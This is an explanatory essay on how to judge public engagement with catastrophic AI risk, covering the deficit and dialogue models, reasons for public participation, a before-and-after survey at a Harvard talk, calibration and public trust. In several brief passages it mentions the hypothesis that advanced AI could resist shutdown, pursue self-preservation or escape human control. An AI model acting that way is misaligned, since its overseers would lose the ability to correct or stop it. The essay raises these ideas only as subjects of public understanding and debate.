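# What counts as success when the public engages on catastrophic AI risk

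## Public engagement with science and with catastrophic AI risk

Public engagement with science is any organised activity in which non-experts learn about, discuss or help decide a question of science or technology. Examples include a museum evening on gene editing and a panel of residents advising a ministry on nuclear waste. Governments, charities and research funders have run such activities for decades, and social scientists have debated for nearly as long whether they work. Since about 2023, organisers have also run them on whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what governments and companies should do about it.

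Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which presumably made it easier to sign.

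The organisers had more than one aim. They wrote in a preamble, reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that they hoped to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In the press release he also asked for guardrails, new institutions and global action. The statement could achieve any one of these aims without the others. For example, millions of people could hear the warning without any government acting on it.

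Public engagement with catastrophic AI risk takes several forms. Hinton gave Oxford University's Romanes Lecture in February 2024 on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the most pessimistic case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, demonstrates for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety cited a survey in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. In 2024 the Belgian government convened a citizens' panel on AI, with 60 members drawn by lot. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Both exercises covered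 AI in general, not only catastrophic risk.

### From public understanding to dialogue

Most of what researchers know about judging such exercises comes from older controversies, and Britain's are the best documented. The modern British history begins with *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The society's scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years, and according to Miller, Bauer and colleagues in *"The Public Understanding of Science" – a generation on*, the society saw public ignorance and indifference as problems to address. Bodmer's group argued that wider understanding would make the country richer, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. It also said that hostility or even indifference to science weakened British industry, and that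 scientists had a duty to communicate.

Later accounts tend to oversimplify the position of Bodmer's group. The group included the limits of scientific method and the nature of risk and uncertainty in what people should understand. It also conceded that understanding would not "automatically lead to a consensus". It noted that nearly all the published surveys of adults measured attitudes to science rather than understanding of it, so it had only indirect evidence of the ignorance it set out to cure. Treating a poll on worry about AI as a measure of knowledge about AI also confuses attitudes with understanding.

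According to *Discussing dialogue*, by Davies, McCallie and colleagues, the British sociologist of science Brian Wynne coined the term "deficit model" in the late 1980s. It describes the assumption behind this movement that public doubt or opposition comes from a lack of knowledge and can be remedied by supplying information. Wynne's best-known case went against this assumption. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 contaminated the Cumbrian hills, government scientists expected restrictions on the sale of sheep to last about three weeks. They based this on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the hills are largely peat, and the restrictions lasted for years. The farmers knew the land and how their sheep grazed it, and they had good grounds for doubting the advice.

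Two public controversies then damaged the deficit model more than sociologists' criticism had. British ministers had long assured people that beef was safe, but in March 1996 the government conceded a probable link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") and a fatal brain disease in humans. Protests over genetically modified (GM) crops and food peaked soon afterwards, and scientists found that repeating the facts did not calm the protests. In 2000 the science and technology committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, published the results of an inquiry into relations between scientists and the public. The committee wrote in the opening paragraph that BSE had "rocked" people's confidence in the scientific advice ministers received (quoted in Down To Earth's *Demystifying science*).

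Lord Jenkin of Roding, who chaired the inquiry, said in the House of Lords on 16 February 2001 (*HL Deb* vol 622) that people liked popular science and valued technology, but that the committee had found "a crisis of trust" in what scientists told them. The committee also warned scientists that people who seem to reject the science are often objecting to a question about values being treated as purely scientific. Its remedy was a "new mood for dialogue", with scientists and officials listening as well as informing. Wynne, a critic of the old approach, was one of the inquiry's two specialist advisers.

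That case rests on the dialogue model, the view that engagement should run both ways, so that experts and institutions also learn and may change. The model spread fast. The government accepted almost all of the committee's 26 detailed recommendations, though it refused separate funding to reward scientists for engaging. Research funders announced a £4.5 million programme on science and society. Within three years ministers had sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops.

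### What changed in practice

The rhetoric changed more than the practice did. In the debate that welcomed the Lords report, Lord Winston, a fertility scientist who chaired the parent committee, told the House that people's first objections to science "are often greater than they are once the issues are clearly explained". He was repeating the deficit model, which the report he was praising was meant to replace.

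Brian Trench, an Irish scholar of science communication, argued in *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models* that the field's account of its move from deficit to dialogue was more a statement of what ought to happen than a description of what did. His review, with a colleague, of scientific societies' publications suggested that the deficit model was still the default in many sectors. Wynne concluded that public engagement had replaced the model more in name than in substance. Eric Jensen and Richard Holliman, who examined British engagement practice in 2016, likewise found it largely deficit-based. Experts quoted in Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report* warned that the report's recommendations were still going unheeded.

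The Royal Society is more optimistic. When it returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026, it described a dramatic shift towards two-way engagement. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the format of engagement can change while scientists' assumptions stay the same. A scientist can hold a facilitated discussion evening and still regard it as a way of correcting people.

Wynne argued that even dialogue exercises meant to help scientists listen to the public usually let scientists set the question. Participants discuss a technology's consequences, especially its risks, but not its direction or purpose. An AI exercise limited to how likely a catastrophe is would fit his description. Participants may care at least as much about who decided to build the systems and who could stop them.

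Not every one-way message belongs to the deficit model. Trench separates plain dissemination from the assumption that an audience disagrees because it is ignorant. A lecture on AI risk becomes deficit communication when the lecturer expects agreement to follow from the facts. Both sides of the AI debate can make this mistake. In the GM dispute, it was mostly scientists and companies who supplied information, to reassure a public more worried than they were. Campaigners on AI supply information to alarm people, and their opponents reply that alarmed people have watched too many films.

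### Three reasons for involving the public

If information alone will not settle a dispute, organisers need another reason to involve the public. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, urged agencies to treat people as citizens rather than subjects in decisions about toxic waste and similar hazards. A year later he set out what became the three standard arguments for public participation. The normative argument is that people in a democracy should have a say in decisions that affect them. The instrumental argument is that participation helps the sponsor, who commissions or pays for the exercise, because people more readily accept decisions they took part in. The substantive argument is that participation improves decisions, because lay people notice problems and solutions that experts miss.

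*Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, by Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, works out what each rationale would mean for the design of an exercise. The differences are large, although the three rationales sound compatible and organisers often invoke them all at once. The table below combines this account with the three criteria for success listed in *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005).

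| Reason | Who takes part | What is open to change | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative: it is right | Everyone with a stake | Any issue, at any stage | The decision has more democratic legitimacy |
| Instrumental: it helps the sponsor | People who could block the decision or must carry it out | Details, with the goal already fixed | People accept the decision in practice |
| Substantive: it improves the decision | People with knowledge the sponsor lacks | The goal too, if new information calls for it | The decision draws on more and better information |

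Suppose a government plans to license the training of the most powerful AI models and invites the public to discuss the plan. A minister acting for the instrumental reason would invite unions, companies and likely protesters, ask them about the details of the licence, and call the exercise a success if the law met little resistance. On the substantive view, success depends on whether a participant spotted a flaw, perhaps that the licence did not cover models a company used only internally, and whether officials fixed it, not on how little resistance the law met. Someone moved by the normative reason would ask why participants could not discuss a ban. The same event could succeed by the minister's standard and fail by the other two.

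How far the reasons conflict is disputed. The US National Academies treated deliberation as capable of serving all three, while Wesselink and colleagues regard them as partly incommensurable. On one point Wesselink and colleagues are plainly right, because a sponsor cannot both fix the goal in advance and leave it open. Compromise is possible over who is invited, but less so over whether the goal is fixed.

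Professionals who work on such exercises mostly have the instrumental reason in mind. Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 environmental professionals in eleven European countries and found that instrumental motives dominated, along with a fourth motive that Fiorino had not listed, legal obligation. Consultations held only because the law requires them tend to be formalities that nobody acts on. An earlier survey of English highway authorities also found a preference for instrumental reasons and almost no mention of democratic ones. Both studies covered established policy fields (water, wildlife and transport), so the proportions may not hold for AI, where much of the policy is still unmade. But organisers there are unlikely to be less tempted to seek acceptance, especially when the sponsor is a company with a product to sell.

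### Communication, consultation and participation

The structure of an engagement exercise limits what it can achieve. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, by Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer (2005), is the usual reference on this. It collects more than 100 named techniques, many of them the same technique under different names, and sorts them by the direction in which information flows.

In public communication, the sponsor gives the public information without asking for a reply. In public consultation, the sponsor collects opinions that people already hold, without any formal dialogue. In public participation, the sponsor and the public exchange information, usually within a group, and the discussion can change the opinions of both. By these definitions, Hinton's lecture is communication, an opinion poll is consultation, and a citizens' assembly is participation. Anthropic's exercise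 falls somewhere between consultation and participation, since people could vote on one another's proposals but did not meet to discuss them.

Rowe and Frewer argue that each kind of engagement needs its own criteria. A leaflet should not be faulted for failing to gather opinions, for example. Their general measure is efficiency, meaning whether the exercise draws full and relevant information from the right people, gets it to the right recipients in a form they take in, and combines it where a joint answer is needed. This is useful because it makes an organiser say who was supposed to learn what. But it doesn't cover what happens after the sponsor has received and understood the result, so a citizens' assembly could score perfectly without changing any law.

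Campaigns also fit the scheme badly. Rowe and Frewer describe information passing between a sponsor and the public, whereas PauseAI talks to the public largely to influence a third party, the government. A campaign that informed its audience efficiently but changed no minister's mind would have failed by its own standards.

Some events are not meant to inform a decision. In Britain's science cafés, for example, people discuss research over a drink. Critics might suspect that these events are really lessons or public relations. Davies and colleagues defend them by arguing that individuals and small groups, scientists included, can learn from one another, and that this has value even if no policy follows. This is a fair defence of a café, but it would be a weak one for a ministry that had promised to listen to the public.

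Practitioners do not agree on the purpose either. Sarah Davies, who led the writing of that defence, later studied British university staff through interviews, focus groups and 273 survey responses. *Constituting Public Engagement* (Davies, 2013) identifies seven different outcomes that they hoped for, from better research to more empowered individuals. Her samples were not representative, but these staff used the term "public engagement" every day.

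### Five views of success

The debate over AI has a similar range of views, and five cover most of it. They partly overlap with Fiorino's reasons. For example, the wish for trust is close to his instrumental argument, but campaigning has no obvious place in his list, which he drew up for government agencies.

- On the first view, engagement succeeds when people understand what the risk is, how strong the evidence for it is and where the experts disagree.
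- Those who put trust first want the public to have confidence in the scientists, companies and regulators handling the technology, preferably because they have earned it.
- Campaigners look for pressure, meaning that enough people care enough about the danger to make governments regulate it.
- For advocates of deliberation, what matters is that a fair cross-section of the public hears balanced evidence, argues it through and reaches a considered judgement, whatever that judgement turns out to be.
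- The most demanding view requires influence, a traceable effect on a decision, rule or routine of an institution, and counts an exercise without one as a failure however much its participants learned.

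## Success as a public that understands the risk

The main reason to judge engagement by what the public understands is that people cannot protect their interests from a threat they don't know about. This argument is stronger for AI than for most hazards. People who live beside a polluted river can eventually smell it, and the Cumbrian farmers could watch their own sheep. Using a chatbot every day gives people little idea whether a far more powerful system would escape control, so most will learn of that possibility from someone else or not at all. On this view, awareness also has to come before the other kinds of success, because voters cannot press a minister about a danger they have never heard of, and a citizens' assembly cannot weigh it.

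The public also has a moral claim to hear when the people building a technology say it might kill everyone, as several did in the 2023 statement. That claim holds whatever the public does with the information.

In the United States, though, shallow awareness of the risk is already common. In a survey that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023, most Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which draws on a survey from June 2026, reports that concern about AI in daily life has grown since. Someone who understands the risk can also explain how the catastrophe is supposed to happen, what evidence there is for it and why some informed people don't believe it. People can agree that the risk is serious without knowing any of this, and a well-read sceptic could know all of it.

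### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's opinions before and after the talk. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, moderated, so the speaker and the moderator evaluated their own event.

Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and people working on AI safety. One objection was that large language models learn from human writing, and so may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

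Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the companies does much to stop them. They rated their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale. They also rated their agreement with the one-sentence 2023 statement. Only the second survey asked how much they had already heard about the arguments.

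About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who answered both. Taking the midpoint of each answer range, the mean risk estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this larger jump only reflects the middle answer moving into the next range up. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Agreement with the 2023 statement had little room to rise, and went from 93 to 96 percent.

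The change depended heavily on how much people had heard before:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. The groups are small. The 60 percent is nine of 15 people, and the fall among self-described experts comes from two. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could engage better with the objections raised in the conversation, but they treat the reversal as tentative, and it could easily be chance.

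### What the design cannot show

Kestin and Soares conclude that a structured event can meaningfully shift how people see the risk, especially newcomers. Opinions in the room did shift that evening, but it is unclear how much of the shift came from the arguments, because the event had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys but heard something else in between. Some people change an answer simply because they have thought about it for an hour. Others, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, may feel pressure to give the answer the speaker hopes for. Kestin and Soares also did not survey the audience again weeks later, when the effect of the speaker's presence had worn off.

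The audience had also chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a nearly identical question, and 93 percent of respondents already agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a poll that July. Awareness campaigns mostly aim to reach people who would never attend such a talk, and the Harvard figures are weak evidence about them. The matched figures may also overstate the rise, because forty people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been likelier to skip the second.

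A larger study could fix all of this and still not show whether anyone understood the argument, because none of the questions tests understanding. A listener who followed the reasoning about why a system with almost any goal could resist a shutdown might have ticked the same box as one who found Soares likeable and frightening. Kestin and Soares argue that the changes were genuine updates of belief, since people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident. But any kind of persuasion, including a good advertisement, would make people more confident in their new beliefs.

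One pattern in the data is mild evidence against reading the rise as learning. Newcomers and well-read attendees gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the well-read. If the hour had mostly taught newcomers what informed people already knew, the two groups should have stayed close. The newcomers may have been right and the well-read too fixed in their views, but it seems at least as likely that the newcomers had heard a strong case for the first time and had not yet heard the best replies to it.

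In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Compared with the control group, people who read the headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, although a ten-point scale gave weaker evidence. Because assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the headlines. Five headlines teach people little about the risk, so belief in it can evidently rise without much understanding.

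The same experiments provide evidence against a common objection to awareness as a goal, that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI does today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on risk assessment in public debate, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and urged attention to AI's current harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines about existential risk reduced worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, participants remained much more worried about these harms than about catastrophe.

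### Confidence and calibration

The Harvard audience's mean confidence also rose, by 0.30 points on the five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among the 15 people with little familiarity, the largest rise of any group. The share of the whole audience who felt very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 percent.

Whether the public's view of the risk is good depends on calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matches the strength of the evidence. A weather forecaster's calibration is easy to check, because it should rain on about 70 percent of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction happens once or never.

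Kestin and Soares labelled the lowest step on the scale "pure guess". A newcomer who started there, and then heard an argument, several objections and the replies, had some reason to move up a step. She might even have become more confident in a middling estimate, which would be sensible. The average for the whole room ended at 3.02, about the middle of the scale.

Research on beginners is less reassuring. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) reports six studies, in four of which people learned an unfamiliar skill by trial, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Their confidence was modest at first, but after a few attempts it quickly outpaced their accuracy because they had built sweeping theories on very few cases. The paper calls this surge the "beginner's bubble". *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review of this literature, also warns that learning can produce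 overconfidence when one would expect better calibration. Lighter contact with a subject may be worse. According to The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, a post on the research, people who read only headlines become surer that they understand the news while understanding it less.

Overconfidence is harder to correct with AI risk. In the diagnosis task, later cases exposed the flaws in people's theories, and their confidence levelled off for a while. A newcomer to AI risk gets no such feedback on her estimate, so her overconfidence could last until she hears a good opposing argument, and she may never hear one.

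Perhaps the most useful thing she could learn is how widely informed people disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Someone who knew this might reasonably become less sure of any particular figure, so a sharp rise in newcomers' confidence after a single talk is a warning sign, though a weak one with 15 people. Reaching the top of the scale is more clearly a bad sign, because Kestin and Soares described that step as a "firm, unchangeable view", and no evidence about AI justifies an unchangeable view, whatever probability it assigns.

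### Knowledge and attitudes to science

Organisers who aim for understanding often expect agreement to come with it. This expectation is called the deficit model, and survey researchers have tested it on science in general for decades. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) is the fullest test, a meta-analysis that pools 193 nationally representative surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. It uses the surveys' raw data rather than published findings, which tend to leave out null results.

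Most of the surveys quizzed people on textbook science, with true-or-false items such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", while others tested knowledge of biology and genetics. All of them asked for opinions on science in general or on a particular field. For each pairing of a knowledge test with an opinion measure, Allum and colleagues estimated how strongly knowledge predicted a favourable attitude among people of the same age, sex and education. This gave them 499 estimates to combine.

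The average correlation was 0.08, so people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz would tend to have attitudes about a twelfth of a standard deviation more favourable. The link stayed statistically significant when Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero to check whether missing surveys could have produced it. But it is tiny, and by itself accounts for less than one percent of the variation in people's attitudes.

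The average also hides large differences between subjects. General knowledge predicted attitudes to science in general fairly consistently, at 0.14, but its link with attitudes was close to zero for GM food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of the specific subject mattered more. Adding up the published coefficients gives a link of about 0.07 between knowledge of biology and genetics and a favourable view of GM food, roughly double the figure for general knowledge but still very small. A 1992 study of British attitudes to agricultural biotechnology, which Allum and colleagues review, suggests one reason why the links are so weak on disputed subjects. The most knowledgeable people held both the most positive and the most negative views, which largely cancelled out in the average.

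Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues later extended the test to most of the world in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024). They used a 2018 survey of 149,000 people in 144 countries and found a positive link in every country except Morocco. Its strength, 0.158, was close to the 0.14 of the earlier analysis. Their measure of knowledge was crude, with only three questions, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine. They also point out that on politically or ethically contested subjects the link can vanish or reverse for groups such as conservatives and religious people, even when it is positive in the whole population.

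Neither team claims that knowledge causes approval. The link may instead arise because people who like science read more about it. Even if the whole link came from knowledge changing attitudes, an organiser who made the public much better informed should expect opinion to move only slightly, and least on the contested subjects that prompt such campaigns.

Applying this to AI also raises a problem that the older surveys didn't face. Scientists disagree with one another about the risk, so "agreeing with the scientists" isn't a single position.

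### Knowledge of AI and worry about AI

Studies of AI conflict on whether people who know more about it also worry more about it, largely because the studies define knowledge differently.

People who are generally familiar with AI tend to be calmer about it. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a correlation of −0.434 between literacy and anxiety among 1,482 students, so the more literate students tended to be less anxious. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, links literacy to negative attitudes only indirectly, through lower anxiety. It also notes that favourable and unfavourable views of AI are not two ends of one scale. A person can leave an evening event seeing both more benefit and more danger than before, and a survey that asked only about concern would record only the danger. However, neither study concerns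 extinction. A student nurse who has stopped worrying about using AI at work may not have formed a view on whether it could escape human control.

At least among specialists, people who know the arguments about catastrophic risk better tend to worry more. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that intelligent systems will pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their main aim. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the concepts least were the least concerned. For example, 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15 percent of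 those who knew the concept.

Field infers that some scepticism among experts may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. He has in effect applied the deficit model to AI researchers, and the usual doubts about that model apply. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature on it. Only about a tenth of those he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the same fellowship programme that supported his study. Knowing a term is also a poor test of whether someone has weighed the idea, since a researcher may reject the claim about self-preservation for good reasons without knowing what its proponents call it.

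His own experiment gives the inference little support. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely moved in any group, and he found no significant difference between the groups. This may only show that reading for under five minutes is too little to change the minds of experts with settled opinions.

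Similar results come from the general public. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 worries, including superintelligence. How much people thought they knew about AI did not predict how worried they were. A randomly chosen half read a longer description of each danger, with examples. The one for superintelligence included the possibility of "the end of all life on earth". These participants were on average 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

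This seems to conflict with the headline experiments of Hoes and Gilardi, but they asked mainly what AI could do, while Travis M. asked how concerned people were. A reader can accept that AI might do something terrible without worrying more about it. Travis M.'s sample was also much smaller, so his study could have missed a modest effect. Together, the studies suggest that a little information can change what people believe about AI more easily than how concerned they are.

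### Measuring understanding itself

Defenders of public understanding can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that knowledge is worth having whichever way opinion moves. A surgeon explains the risks of an operation so that the patient can decide, and she has not failed if the patient decides against it. *Scientists' Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement* (2016) maintains that knowledge is rarely a dominant driver of attitudes to science, but adds that this does not make raising knowledge unimportant. Bodmer's group took much the same view in 1985.

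I think the reply improves on the original position, because it gives organisers a way to test their own honesty. An organiser who wants the public to understand the risk should be willing to say beforehand that she would be content if informed people became less worried. The lower estimates of the two Harvard experts would then count neither for nor against the event.

The case for awareness rests on the claim that people need knowledge to protect themselves, but knowledge protects people only if it leads to action. If understanding is valuable as a means to protection, its defenders have to show that this action happens, and CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. If understanding is valuable for its own sake, a lack of mobilisation doesn't count against it, but then the public has no more reason to learn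 about catastrophic AI risk than about many other subjects worth understanding.

Whichever defence they choose, organisers need measures that don't reward agreement, and quizzes are the obvious start. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes three ways researchers have assessed AI literacy (knowledge tests, self-ratings and practical projects) and introduces a scenario-based survey to find out whether people recognise how generative AI fails and what risks follow. Something similar could work for catastrophic risk, as long as both sides accept the answers. A quiz could ask what "instrumental convergence" claims, or whether some leading researchers reject the warnings, but not whether advanced AI will resist a shutdown, because that is in dispute.

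A quiz can also measure calibration if people say how sure they are of each answer. About 80 percent of the answers they call 80 percent certain should be right. Newcomers who left the Harvard event more confident would have good reason to be if their scores had also risen. Otherwise, they would be in the beginner's bubble.

Argument repertoire is a better measure of how well people understand the dispute itself. Cappella, Price and Nir describe it in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*. Researchers ask people for the reasons behind their own opinion and then for the reasons that someone with the opposite opinion might have. Each relevant reason on either side earns a point, according to the wiki entry *Argument repertoire*. Cappella and colleagues found the measure reliable, and people who scored highly were more likely to attend online discussion groups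 during the 2000 American presidential election.

Reasons to fear advanced AI and reasons to doubt the danger need separate scores. Suppose two attendees can each give one reason for fear and none for doubt before a talk. Afterwards the first can give four reasons for fear and still none for doubt, while the second can give two of each. Both can now give four reasons, but the first has learned one side's case and only the second has come to understand the dispute.

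Educated, older and politically interested people score higher on argument repertoire to begin with, so an evaluator should compare each person's score with their own earlier one, not with other people's. The score also does not reflect whether a person's reasons are true, and it may be higher for people who simply enjoy debating.

Some evidence suggests that the format of an event can improve these scores. *Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion*, based on a survey of 1,684 Americans in early 2000, found support for the idea that people who meet disagreement in political conversation are better at giving reasons for views they oppose. Kestin's decision to put objections to Soares was therefore sensible if the aim was understanding. Whether it worked is unknown, but the second survey could have tested this by asking each person for the best reason to think that Soares was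 wrong.

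## Success as public trust

Few people will follow the dispute over AI risk closely enough to judge it for themselves, even if the talks and quizzes improve. Most will have to take someone's word, perhaps that of a regulator or the company selling the technology. Some organisers therefore judge engagement by whether it raises public trust. They fear that mistrustful people will refuse technology that would help them and ignore sound warnings because they don't trust the source.

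The first fear is prominent in British policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, telling Parliament in January 2025 that "a fearful public" had too often failed to grasp the potential of British science, and that ministers "must inspire confidence".

In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, published by the Tony Blair Institute think tank, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) argue that the government will struggle to carry out its AI plans without broad public support. They cite GM crops, which could ease food shortages but still have a small market in many countries because people dislike them. They also cite Germany, where they say the decision to close nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident raised electricity prices and slowed progress on climate goals.

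The figures come from a survey of 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025. The polling company Ipsos recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected addresses and, according to its report *What the UK thinks about AI*, gives a tablet and data connection to people who lack them. The sample should therefore represent people who are rarely online better than most internet polls do.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents named a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using generative AI, more than named privacy (32 percent) or ethics (28 percent). Thirty-nine percent saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20 percent mainly as an opportunity. Among workers, 56 percent of those who had not used generative AI in the past year considered it a risk to society, compared with 26 percent of those who used it weekly at work. The difference between users and non-users remained after Gilbert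 and Zandermann controlled for age, income, education and similar factors.

As Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge, people who like AI may use it more, so the figures don't show that raising trust would raise use. The figures also have little bearing on catastrophic risk. The 38 percent doubted AI's output, and someone can doubt a chatbot's answers while believing everything its maker says about safety. The doubt is also often reasonable, because generative AI produces plausible falsehoods. Younger people cited it more than older people did, although they were keener on AI overall. Gilbert and Zandermann suggest that younger people know the tools' limits better. An organiser who talked them out of their mistrust would make them worse users of AI.

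Gilbert and Zandermann ask for "justified trust", meaning confidence that the people deploying AI have good intentions and that the systems work. They say marketing cannot produce it. Some of their proposals, such as trials of AI in public services and new laws where protection is missing, would give people better reasons for trust. Others, such as open days and broadcast lectures, could raise trust even if no AI system changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 supports the first kind. Seventy-two percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier, though people may predict their own comfort badly.

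### Missing trust as a new deficit

Wynne, who named the deficit model, thinks that dialogue staged to restore trust revives that model. *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (Wynne 2006) lists five versions of it. In the original, the public lacks knowledge. In the second, the public lacks trust, and institutions expect to fix this with more information or openness, so that people come to understand the institutions' good motives. Both versions blame the public and give institutions no reason to examine their own conduct, and Wynne calls such explanations alibis.

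One example is the British government's ten-year plan for science, published in 2004. Like the House of Lords report, it promised early public debate. But the government said it wanted this debate because public scepticism, caused by poor engagement, might otherwise hold technologies back, so ministers had decided what a good result was before the debate began.

Wynne also doubts the usual history, in which the British trusted scientists until BSE and then stopped, because he finds plenty of open mistrust before 1996. He thinks much of what looked like trust was reluctant dependence on experts people couldn't avoid. He doesn't think the public mistrusts science in general, since people are enthusiastic about some of it and wary of the rest.

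Wynne reports that people worry most about effects nobody has predicted when field studies let them answer in their own words. They rarely demand that the work stop. They typically want an admission from scientists that surprises are possible, a plan that names who will be in charge of dealing with them, and a say over the purposes driving the technology. Officials do not meet any of these requests by repeating a risk assessment.

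AI companies do better on the first of these demands than the promoters of GM crops did. The heads of three of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which does not claim that everything is under control. The third demand is harder for them, because a company can hold a dialogue about a model's dangers without asking whether it should build the model. Greater trust after such a dialogue would be a poor measure of how well the company had listened.

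Wynne's argument relies on his reading of official documents and on qualitative fieldwork, so it cannot show how much mistrust institutions bring on themselves and how much comes from rumour or bad reporting. He claims only that institutions are part of the cause. He calls public confidence in science "a necessary condition for modern society", but criticises institutions that seek it without asking whether they have earned it.

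### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or body they are judging. In her account, trustworthiness consists of competence, honesty and reliability. People trust a successful fraudster who doesn't deserve it, and they may distrust an honest official because the ministry is disgraced. O'Neill therefore rejects "more trust" as an aim. She argues that people should trust only the trustworthy, and that institutions should give them evidence to judge who is. Publishing more information is not enough, she argues, if the people receiving it can't assess it.

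Her distinction matters for claims about AI safety. Suppose a company announces that its new model poses a very low risk of catastrophe, and a public event persuades 1,000 people to believe it. If the evidence is strong, the event has spared them needless alarm. If the evidence is weak, it has made them less likely to press the company for better tests, and persuading fewer people would have done less harm. A poll on trust would show the same rise in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to know how strong the evidence is, which outsiders can seldom find out without the company's help.

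### An outside check on a safety claim

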